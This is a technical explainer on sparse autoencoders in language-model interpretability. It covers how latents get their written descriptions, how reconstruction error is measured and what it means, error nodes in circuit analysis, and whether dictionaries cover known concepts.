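# Checking whether sparse autoencoder explanations of language models can be trusted

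## Sparse autoencoders and what an explanation of a feature claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the numbers inside a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites those numbers as a short list of active units, and a second language model then describes each unit from the texts that activate it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists two such descriptions, "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers", among the early results. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its output.

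OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Later that year, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4. Nobody can check descriptions of that many units by hand. It is also not obvious what checking a description would involve, because a two-word label can mean several quite different things.

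### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 entries. Most SAE work is on the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

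Activations are often hard to interpret one number at a time. In parts of the network where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, researchers call the individual numbers neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a single neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect individual numbers in the residual stream to be interpretable, since no operation there singles out the individual axes. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would change the numbers entirely but leave the model's outputs the same.

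Superposition is the leading explanation. From here on, a feature means a property that the language model itself represents. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model gives each feature a direction in the space of activations, and fits in more features than there are dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colour. Three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, represent red, green and blue, and each colour is the sum of these arrows, scaled by the amounts present. This fits three features into two dimensions, but different colours can land on the same point. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0). The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours ever occur together.

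Language is sparse in this way because any one sentence lacks most of the properties a text could have. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five invented features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have since proved when a simple decoder can recover which features are active. With *d* dimensions and *n* suitably spread directions, it succeeds on almost all combinations when the expected number of active features is up to the order of *d*/log *n*. It is guaranteed to succeed on every combination only up to the order of √*d* active features. *From Approximation to Emergence*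 (2026) describes rare features as the natural candidates for sharing dimensions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

So superposition can happen, but whether it makes neurons in large language models hard to read is less certain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons, and that methods like the SAE can find readable units where there is no superposition. Readable units are therefore weak evidence that the SAE has separated features that overlapped in the model.

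### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE takes an activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

The top line is the encoder and the bottom line is the decoder. The encoder outputs the sparse code $z$, a list of $m$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a latent. The number $z_j$ is the latent's activation on the token, and $d_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The $m$ directions together form the dictionary, and its width $m is normally much larger than $d$. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, which is 32 for every number in the model's activation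 $x$. The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second adds up the latents' values, with $\lambda$ setting the trade-off. What researchers would really like to penalise is the number of active latents, whose average over tokens is L0. But a small change in the weights usually leaves a count where it was, so a count gives training no slope to follow.

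The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that the SAE understates a latent's strength even when the right latent is active. Suppose a latent's direction has length one and its true strength on a token is $a$, with $a > \lambda/2$. If the SAE gives it strength $z$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$.

Common SAEs differ mainly in $\sigma$, the rule that decides which latents count as active. Suppose four latents get raw encoder values of 5.0, 3.0, 0.4 and −1.0 on one token, and 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −2.0 on another.

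- ReLU keeps every positive value, so three latents on each token, and relies on the penalty during training to make positive values rare.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token, where $k$ is the active budget. At $k = 2$ it keeps 5.0 and 3.0 on one token and 0.9 and 0.3 on the other. Gao and colleagues could then drop the penalty on $z$, and the shrinkage with it.
- BatchTopK pools the budget over a batch of tokens. With $k = 2$ and two tokens it keeps the four largest values wherever they fall, here three on one token and one on the other. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training they switch to one fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest value that survived, so that a token's code no longer depends on its neighbours in the batch.
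- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes any value above it unchanged. If all the thresholds were 0.5, then 5.0, 3.0 and 0.9 would survive. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it on L0 directly, using an approximate slope to get past the jump.

The rule affects how to interpret a latent's absence from the resulting list. Under TopK, a latent can be missing from a token's code because $k$ others had larger values there, even if its own value was high. Under JumpReLU, a latent is missing only if its own value did not exceed its threshold.

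### Where the written description comes from

The training loss doesn't measure meaning, so descriptions of the latents have to be added after training. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they pick 40 extracts of 32 tokens, mark the activating tokens and note how strong the activation was. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, then uses these extracts to write a short description. This costs about $200 per million latents. For one latent, the extracts included phrases about returning to something, circling back and being forced to retreat, and the explainer described verbs and prepositions of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal.

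The explanation depends on which extracts the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest activations gives specific descriptions that fit those examples but miss the weaker ones. Sampling evenly across all strengths can give descriptions too broad to be useful. An explainer that sees 32-token extracts will probably miss a property that only shows over several pages. For some latents there are no extracts at all. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, 15% never activated on the 10 million tokens.

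A latent can also be described by its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to do this. VocabProj multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and lists the tokens that score highest and lowest. TokenChange increases the latent's activation on a few dozen random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. An explainer model then writes a description from those lists. Most descriptions, though, are still based on texts that activate the latent.

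### Four claims behind one label

Take an invented latent. Its strongest extracts come from a lease, a software licence and a loan agreement, and the explainer has written "legal language". Someone who relies on that label may be relying on any of four claims:

1. The description predicts when the latent fires.
2. The latent matches a feature, something the model itself represents.
3. The latent affects the model's output.
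4. The dictionary accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole.

Much of the literature calls latents "features", which assumes that each latent matches something in the model. Any one of the four claims can be true while the others are false.

Suppose the latent really fires only on wording that creates an obligation in a contract, such as "the tenant shall". The explainer saw only legal extracts, so the label looked right, but the latent does not fire on statutes, wills or court reports. The description is then wrong, even though the model may represent contractual obligation, the latent may track it and influence the next words, and the dictionary may be excellent. Gao and colleagues discuss a real case of this kind, a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly on an automated measure because the measure gave little weight to false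 positives. They expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries widen and latents become more specific.

A label can be accurate even if the latent doesn't correspond to a single feature in the model. Suppose a latent fires on legal text and on little else. Legal text is formal, has numbered sections, and repeats defined terms. The model might represent each of these properties separately and have no single feature for law. A latent that blends them would still match the label, and removing it would still change the output because it contains parts of real features. The reconstruction could also be just as good. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point with an example in which "cat" and "car" look like two features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures, even though either pair of directions spans the same plane.

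A latent can also match a feature imperfectly. Barez and colleagues describe absorption, in which a latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word has taken over part of its direction. Good descriptions are also easy to get. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs whose directions they had frozen at random or held near a random start, and the description scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs. The claim that a latent matches a feature is also the hardest of the four to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not confident in any of them.

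Even if the model represents legal language at this layer and the latent captures it, the latent may do nothing, because later layers may use other features instead. Perhaps more often, the latent does something other than what its label suggests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show a latent that activates mostly on sentences about business competition but promotes the concept of war when they turn it up. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" explain the connection, but nobody would guess the effect from the activating texts. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that pushes the model towards words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Barez and colleagues define features as causally relevant, so for them a latent with no effect would not match a feature. This definition is reasonable, but it makes it easy to assume an effect that nobody has measured.

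Finally, suppose a user pastes in a lease and asks whether to sign, and the model advises against it. The latent is active, its label is accurate, the feature is real, and removing it softens the advice. "The model recognised legal language and became cautious" could still be a poor explanation, because the advice might depend mostly on a clause about the deposit. The dictionary might have no latent for that clause, which would leave the information in the reconstruction error, which the latents' labels don't describe. That error can be large. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

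How many of these claims need to be true depends on what the explanation is used for. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding unknown patterns in data, such as which properties of a headline go with more clicks. Accurate prediction is enough there, because the conclusion is about headlines and does not depend on how the model works. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave a piece of legal advice needs the claim about the feature's effect to be true, and usually the claim about completeness too.

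Evidence for one claim about a feature does not establish another, so each claim needs its own kind of check. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate what one can learn by observing a model from what one can learn only by intervening in it. They argue that if a description correctly predicts when a feature fires on new text, that is observational evidence and does not show the feature's causal role.

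| Claim about the latent "legal language" | Kind of check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The description predicts when the latent fires | Give a second language model only the description and ask it which new texts activate the latent; reword the texts and see whether the latent stays active | Observation |
| The latent matches a feature | Compare the SAE with one that has random directions; train it again from a different random start and look for the same latent | Observation |
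| The latent affects the output | Remove its contribution (ablation) or add more of its direction (steering), and measure how the output changes | Intervention on one latent |
| The dictionary accounts for the behaviour | Run the model on the reconstruction and measure what it loses; look for known concepts that have no latent | Intervention on the whole layer, plus observation |

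## Measuring what the reconstruction loses

The latents' descriptions leave out the reconstruction error, so the larger the error, the weaker any claim that the dictionary accounts for the model's behaviour. Researchers measure the error by comparing $\hat{x}$ with the original activation $x$, or by comparing the original model's predictions with those of the patched model, which runs on $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$ at one layer. An SAE can score very well on the first comparison and poorly on the second.

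### Error in the activation

The mean squared error over $N$ tokens is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2$$

This number grows with the size of the activations, so it means little on its own. Explained variance divides it by the variation there was to reproduce:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}$$

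where $\mu$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always outputs $\mu$ scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

SAELens and SAEBench, two common software packages for SAEs, have instead taken the ratio separately for each token and then averaged, which gives more weight to tokens close to the mean. Suppose two tokens have squared distances of 100 and 1 from the mean, and squared errors of 10 and 0.5. The formula above gives 90%, while averaging over tokens gives 70%.

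Even with an agreed formula, explained variance barely reflects errors on rare features. Suppose the average squared distance from the mean is 100, and the SAE misses a feature that has strength 5 and occurs on one token in 10,000. The miss adds 25/10,000, or 0.0025, to the mean squared error. Explained variance falls by only 0.0025 percentage points, even if the feature determines the model's answer whenever it occurs.

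A method can also score well without a dictionary of features. K-means clustering replaces each activation with the centre of the nearest cluster, without splitting it into parts. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports that k-means explains 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs reconstruct the activations of a model with random weights about as well as those of a trained one. In artificial data where researchers know the true features, a dictionary can explain most of the variance while recovering few of those features.

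### Error in the output

A language model's loss is the average of $-\log p(\text{correct next token})$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The simplest measure of damage is the rise in loss, $L_{\text{patch}} - L_{\text{orig}}$.

The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the whole distribution. If $p$ is the original model's distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the patched model's, then

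$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose that after "the tenant" the original model gives "shall" 50%, "must" 40% and "will" 10%, and the patched model gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. If the next word is "shall", the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.68 nats. For this reason Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, recommends KL divergence over loss. One reader of that post doubted that an SAE needs to be so faithful, because some differences among wrong tokens may be noise that isn't worth explaining. This objection is fair if the aim is to explain why the model predicts well, but weaker if the aim is to explain its mistakes.

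Many papers report neither number and give "loss recovered" instead:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{patch}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{abl}}$ is the loss after removing the activation, usually by setting it to zero. A hypothetical model might have a loss of 3.0 nats normally, 3.3 when patched and 12 when zero-ablated. Loss recovered would be $1 - 0.3/9$, or 97%, even though patching cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 5.0% to 3.7%, a fall of about a quarter. The percentage is high because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. The zero-ablated model does worse than a predictor that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability, which would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

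There is no agreed alternative to zero. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, list earlier work that used zeros, averages over the training data and added noise, and they propose the constant that gives the lowest loss. Among constant replacements, theirs makes the denominator as small as possible, and so makes loss recovered hardest to score well on. Some authors avoid ablation. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, uses $2 - L_{\text{patch}}/L_{\text{orig}}$ and warns against comparing the result with loss recovered. The invented model's scores show why:

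| Measure | Result for the same patched model |
|---|---|
| Rise in loss | 0.3 nats |
| Loss recovered, ablated loss of 12 nats | 97% |
| Loss recovered, ablated loss of 8 nats | 94% |
| $2 - L_{\text{patch}}/L_{\text{orig}}$ | 90% |

An explanation can recover a respectable percentage of the loss and still be useless. Researchers tested an explanation of a small model that judges whether brackets balance. The explanation recovered 72% of the loss, but the resulting loss was 1.22 nats. Ignoring the input and always giving a 26% chance of "balanced", the true rate in the data, would have done better, with a loss of 0.573 nats.

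### Converting the rise into lost training compute

In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued that a loss increase such as 0.3 nats should be judged by how much less compute it would take to train a model that is only as good as the patched one. A language model's loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but more and more slowly, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

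To convert the patched model's loss into compute, we fit the curve $L(C)$ to models of the same family, find the compute $C'$ at which $L(C') = L_{\text{patch}}$, and report $C'/C$. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.3 nats around the original model's level, then our example's patched model, whose loss is 0.3 nats higher, matches a model trained with a tenth of the original's compute. For a much weaker model, at a point on the curve where ten times the compute lowers the loss by a full nat, the same 0.3-nat increase would be equivalent to losing only about half the compute.

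In 2024, the best result Bushnaq knew of was the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs at the time would come out between 1% and 10%, and said that even 50% would be surprising for any model that wasn't tiny.

Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 work, largely agreed and called loss recovered with a zero baseline misleadingly high. Elsewhere, Gao suggested that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on that measure, despite having only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities. Gao also wanted to measure whether people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a latent to be active. Some second measure is needed because the model's own neurons or axes reconstruct an activation perfectly without explaining it.

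Neel Nanda, who has co-written several SAE papers, also thought the problem was real and easy to overlook, but pointed out that the right scaling curve is hard to find. Nanda usually reports the plain rise in loss. An exchange about GPT-2 small shows the difficulty. Joseph Bloom had published SAEs for it that raised the loss from about 3.3 nats to just under 3.6. Bushnaq replied that 0.3 nats is roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Bloom found this plausible, but the two sets of losses came from different text and different tokenizers, and there is no smaller GPT-2 to compare with. Models with equal loss can also have different abilities, so even a good conversion shows only the scale of the damage, not which abilities suffered.

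Nanda and Bushnaq disagreed about whether the reconstruction loss matters. Nanda guessed that SAEs can be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and thought researchers should judge them by how they do on practical tasks. Someone who only wants to monitor one behaviour may not need a dictionary that works on all text. Bushnaq was not persuaded, and gave an extreme case. A single token in a single context has only one activation vector. A dictionary containing just that vector reconstructs it perfectly, but the resulting explanation is nonsense on any other text. Bushnaq worried that a milder version of this happens whenever an SAE does well on a narrow set of prompts and badly overall, since the model presumably uses general algorithms that the SAE has failed to capture. One reply was that large models may be collections of many narrow heuristics, in which case narrow explanations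 could be correct. The exchange did not settle this. Still, an explanation with good reconstruction only on certain prompts seems to be supported only on those prompts, and predicting how the model will behave elsewhere needs further evidence.

### Whether the error is harmless noise

If the error were random noise, the descriptions might still cover everything of interest. Gurnee tested whether the error behaves like random noise, using GPT-2 small, Bloom's SAEs and 2 million tokens. Gurnee replaced each token's activation with either its reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, depending on the layer.

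Gurnee ruled out two simple causes of the gap. Shortening the original activation to the length of the SAE reconstruction had almost no effect, so the gap isn't explained by reconstructions' tendency to be too short. The gap also mostly stayed above a factor of two when only one token was replaced, so it isn't explained by errors building up over many tokens. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, at 0.9 to 1.7 times the random figure.

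In the original post, Gurnee questioned whether random points were a fair comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but the model only uses 500. A random error spreads over all 1,000, so on average half of its squared length falls in dimensions the model ignores. An SAE's error would fall mostly in the 500 it uses. One commenter suggested that the result could be a good sign. If the SAE had found the right directions and only got the strengths slightly wrong, its errors would lie along directions that later layers use, whereas a random error is nearly perpendicular to each of them. Gurnee replied that nearly every reconstruction should then be much worse than random, but many were not, and some were very bad.

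In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the experiment with more realistic errors. They took two unrelated activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and moved the original activation in the direction $x_1 - x_2$, again by the same distance as the SAE's error. If activations are sums of feature directions, so is this difference. They also tried artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Both kinds of error generally did about as much damage as the SAE's. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

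SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful for their size, at least in GPT-2 small, because the better baseline shows that realistic errors of this size are damaging too. This is somewhat reassuring about the training method, but not about the explanation, because the patched model's predictions are just as bad as before.

These experiments also help explain why explained variance is a poor guide to loss. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved activations from 1,000 prompts gradually away from their starting points. The final layer changed little at first, then sharply. The steepest change came after 41 steps on average when they moved towards another real activation, and after 52 when they moved towards a random point with matching statistics. An error can therefore have almost no effect or a large one,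 depending on its direction and on whether it is large enough to leave the region where the final layer changes little.

### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error they could predict from the activation itself. They fitted the best linear map $B$ so that

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

leaving out the constant term for simplicity. What $Bx$ captures is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. To see why the split is interesting, imagine an SAE that ignores one direction $u$ (of length one) and reconstructs everything else perfectly. Its error is $(u \cdot x)\,u$, which is a linear function of $x$. Missing directions can thus show up as linear error, and a larger dictionary might learn them.

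They ran this on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from 300 passages. They fitted the map on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest. The linear part accounted for 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear function of the activation explained more of the variation in the error's squared length, 70–95%. Shrinkage was not the main reason the error was linearly predictable. If $Bx$ were only restoring lost length, it would point the same way as $x$, but the cosine similarity between them was about 0.5.

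In the middle layers, making the SAE wider at the same L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. Letting more latents be active did reduce the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues also kept the dictionary fixed and chose the active latents for each activation with a slower, more accurate search. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. If the pattern continues in larger SAEs, width alone will not remove the error.

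Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear part of the error differs in kind from the linear part by training a new SAE on each. They used the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE in which the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of their descriptions. These modest differences are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer features that an SAE could still learn, but they don't show what it does contain. Omitting the nonlinear part still harms the model's predictions, since adding either part back into the patched model improved the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

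They found that the tokens a small SAE reconstructs badly are mostly the same ones a larger SAE does. An average error over a large body of text can therefore hide a type of text that every available SAE reconstructs badly. Anyone relying on an explanation of a particular answer should check the error on the tokens of the prompt that produced it.

### Error nodes in circuit analysis

A circuit explains a behaviour as a chain of causes, in which latents at one layer affect latents at later layers and finally the output. Studying one requires SAEs at several layers at once, and each SAE adds its own error. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out that replacing several layers together can produce interactions that can't be predicted from the results for each layer alone. They also note that SAEs trained one layer at a time can waste capacity on information that the residual stream merely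 carries forward. They instead predict each later layer from an earlier one with a linear map plus a constant, and train the later SAE only on what the map misses.

The usual way round the damage is to put the error back. Writing $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, researchers represent the activation as

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j + \varepsilon$$

and treat $\varepsilon$ as an extra node in the circuit, the error node. The model then runs exactly as it did originally. But this holds for any SAE, however bad, because $\varepsilon$ makes up whatever the latents lack. A circuit with error nodes that reproduces the model's behaviour is no evidence that its latents explain the behaviour.

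What matters is how much of the effect passes through the error nodes. Let $m$ be the quantity to explain, such as how strongly the model favours "don't sign" over "sign" when a user asks about a lease. If $g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation, then to a first approximation

$$m(x) - m(b_{\text{dec}}) \approx \sum_j z_j\,(g \cdot d_j) + g \cdot \varepsilon$$

Suppose the left side is 2.0, the latents contribute 0.8 and the error contributes 1.2. An account that names a "legal language" latent and a few others but omits the error covers 40% of the effect. The influence of the clause about the deposit could well be in the other 60%.

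The total contribution of the error nodes can also be misleading. If they contribute +1.5 at one token and −1.5 at another, the total is zero, even though both contributions matter. It is therefore worth also removing the error nodes and measuring how much the behaviour changes.

Researchers can trace some of the error to earlier parts of the model. For one SAE in Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted between 6% and 10% of the error from the SAE reconstructions of the components feeding into the SAE's layer, which left the great majority unexplained.

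### Training the SAE on the model's output

Ordinary SAE training only looks at the activation, so nothing tells the SAE which errors the model is sensitive to. End-to-end training adds the KL divergence between the original and patched models to the training loss. It works, but it requires running the language model in full at every step, which roughly quadruples the computation. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains the SAE in the ordinary way and uses the combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

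$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\right)$$

Training resets $\alpha$ on each batch so that the two terms are equal in size. Dropping the squared error would be risky, because the SAE's reconstruction could then lead to the right output through different computations in the model.

On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this short stage reduced the rise in loss by 20–50%, so at least half of the rise remained. It generally matched full end-to-end training with 40 or more active latents per token, but did worse with 20. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit, so a good part of the damage from ordinary SAEs seems to come from a simple error that is easy to fix.

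It is less clear that the explanations improve. Karvonen ran the fine-tuned SAEs through SAEBench, which includes tests of how well latents match known concepts, and got mixed results. SAEs with the ReLU rule got better at isolating single concepts and at changing one attribute of a subject without disturbing others, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. Lee and Heimersheim had earlier found that the latents of end-to-end SAEs in GPT-2 small did not influence the output more than those of ordinary SAEs. A low loss is also weaker evidence that an SAE's latents are right if the SAE was trained on the patched model's output, because the training aimed to reduce that loss.

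### What to report and what a large error refutes

A useful report gives the original and patched losses in nats, names the text they were measured on, and states the layer, dictionary width and L0. From these two losses and the ablated loss, a reader can work out any of the percentages. Without the two losses, "97% recovered" is almost impossible to interpret. The report is more useful if it also gives the mean and spread of the KL divergence, since Gurnee found many very bad reconstructions as well as many ordinary ones. Explained variance needs to be reported with its formula. For an explanation of a single answer, the error on that prompt and the share of the effect passing through error nodes matter more than any average. The rise in loss also varies with depth, and bounds on the original model's loss depend on that rise.

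A large error shows that the dictionary does not account for the model's behaviour on that text. It also weakens any conclusion drawn from the absence of a latent. For example, an auditor who sees no active latent about deposits cannot conclude that the model ignored the deposit.

It does not refute claims about a single latent, such as the claim that a description predicts when the latent fires. Researchers can test the latent's effect by subtracting $z_j d_j$ from the original activation and leaving everything else, including the error, in place.

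A small reconstruction error does not show that another training run would find the same directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs trained with limited compute whose reconstruction appeared to have stopped improving, yet dictionaries trained from different random starts were hardly more alike than random dictionaries would be.

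## Checking whether the dictionary contains the concept

An auditor who searches the latents' descriptions for "deposit" and finds nothing still doesn't know whether the model used information about the deposit when it advised against the lease. The model may have a deposit feature that the SAE never learned, the SAE may cover deposits with several latents labelled "money", "rented housing" and "refunds", or the explainer model may have described a deposit latent badly.

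In 2024, Anthropic researchers found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in an SAE with 34 million latents, even though their model, Claude 3 Sonnet, could list all the boroughs when asked (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, *Resurrecting the Salmon*, 2025). The model may not have had a separate feature for each of the other boroughs at the layer the SAE was trained on, but the missing latents don't show whether it did.

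Concept coverage is the share of the model's features that have a matching latent in the dictionary. Researchers can't compute this share directly for a real model because nobody has a full list of its features. They can only pick a set of concepts, such as boroughs, and count how many have latents, or build artificial data whose features they know. Concept coverage differs from pool coverage, which is about whether a sample of text has already activated the latents that new text will activate.

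### How often the concept occurs

Missing a rare feature adds little to an SAE's average squared error, so one more latent reduces that error most if it represents a strong or common feature. Representing a feature that appears on one token in 100,000 reduces the error a hundred times as much as representing an equally strong one that appears on one token in 10 million.

The Anthropic researchers measured this effect on Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for latents for concepts such as chemical elements and cities in SAEs of three widths, and compared the results with how often each concept appeared in the training data. More common concepts were more likely to have a latent, and wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that ever activate). The SAE with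 34 million latents had only about 12 million live ones, so a concept had an even chance if it occurred slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need roughly a billion live latents to have an even chance of containing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Image models provide a similar example. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents to labels on bird photographs and reports that "purple underparts" had no latent of its own. The paper attributes this to how few of the photographs show the trait.

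The relevant frequency is how often the concept appears in the SAE's training text. Deposits may come up in every document a letting agent handles and still be rare in the web pages used to train the SAE.

### A test where the features are known

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding up known features, so they could count how many an SAE had found. They used 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. To imitate the long tail of real text, they made the features' frequencies range from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. They gave every SAE the correct width and L0, and compared each feature with the latent whose direction was closest.

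All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the 3,200 features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each recovered only 7–9%, or fewer than 300. (A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and training makes the small inner ones reconstruct the activation on their own.) Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

The feature frequencies help explain why reconstruction was so much better than recovery. With the range of frequencies used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features with little increase in reconstruction error. Latents that match no feature can presumably still reduce the error a bit by pointing in a direction between several features.

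It was possible to recover the features in this test, even with 20 features packed into 100 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues gave all the features the same frequency, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 on the same data while explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. I don't expect these percentages to carry over to language models, where features are correlated and their number is unknown. Still, the test shows that explaining 71% of the variance need not mean capturing anything like 71% of the concepts.

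### Latents that exist but mislead

A latent with the right label may cover only part of the concept or mix it with something else, so finding one isn't enough. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent activates. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are.

Splitting happens when a wider or sparser dictionary divides one concept among several latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give an example from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They looked for a latent for words that begin with L and found two, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. Someone who had found only the capital-L latent would see that it didn't activate on "lease" and might conclude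 that the model hadn't represented the first letter. Splitting does little harm once both latents are known. To detect it, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

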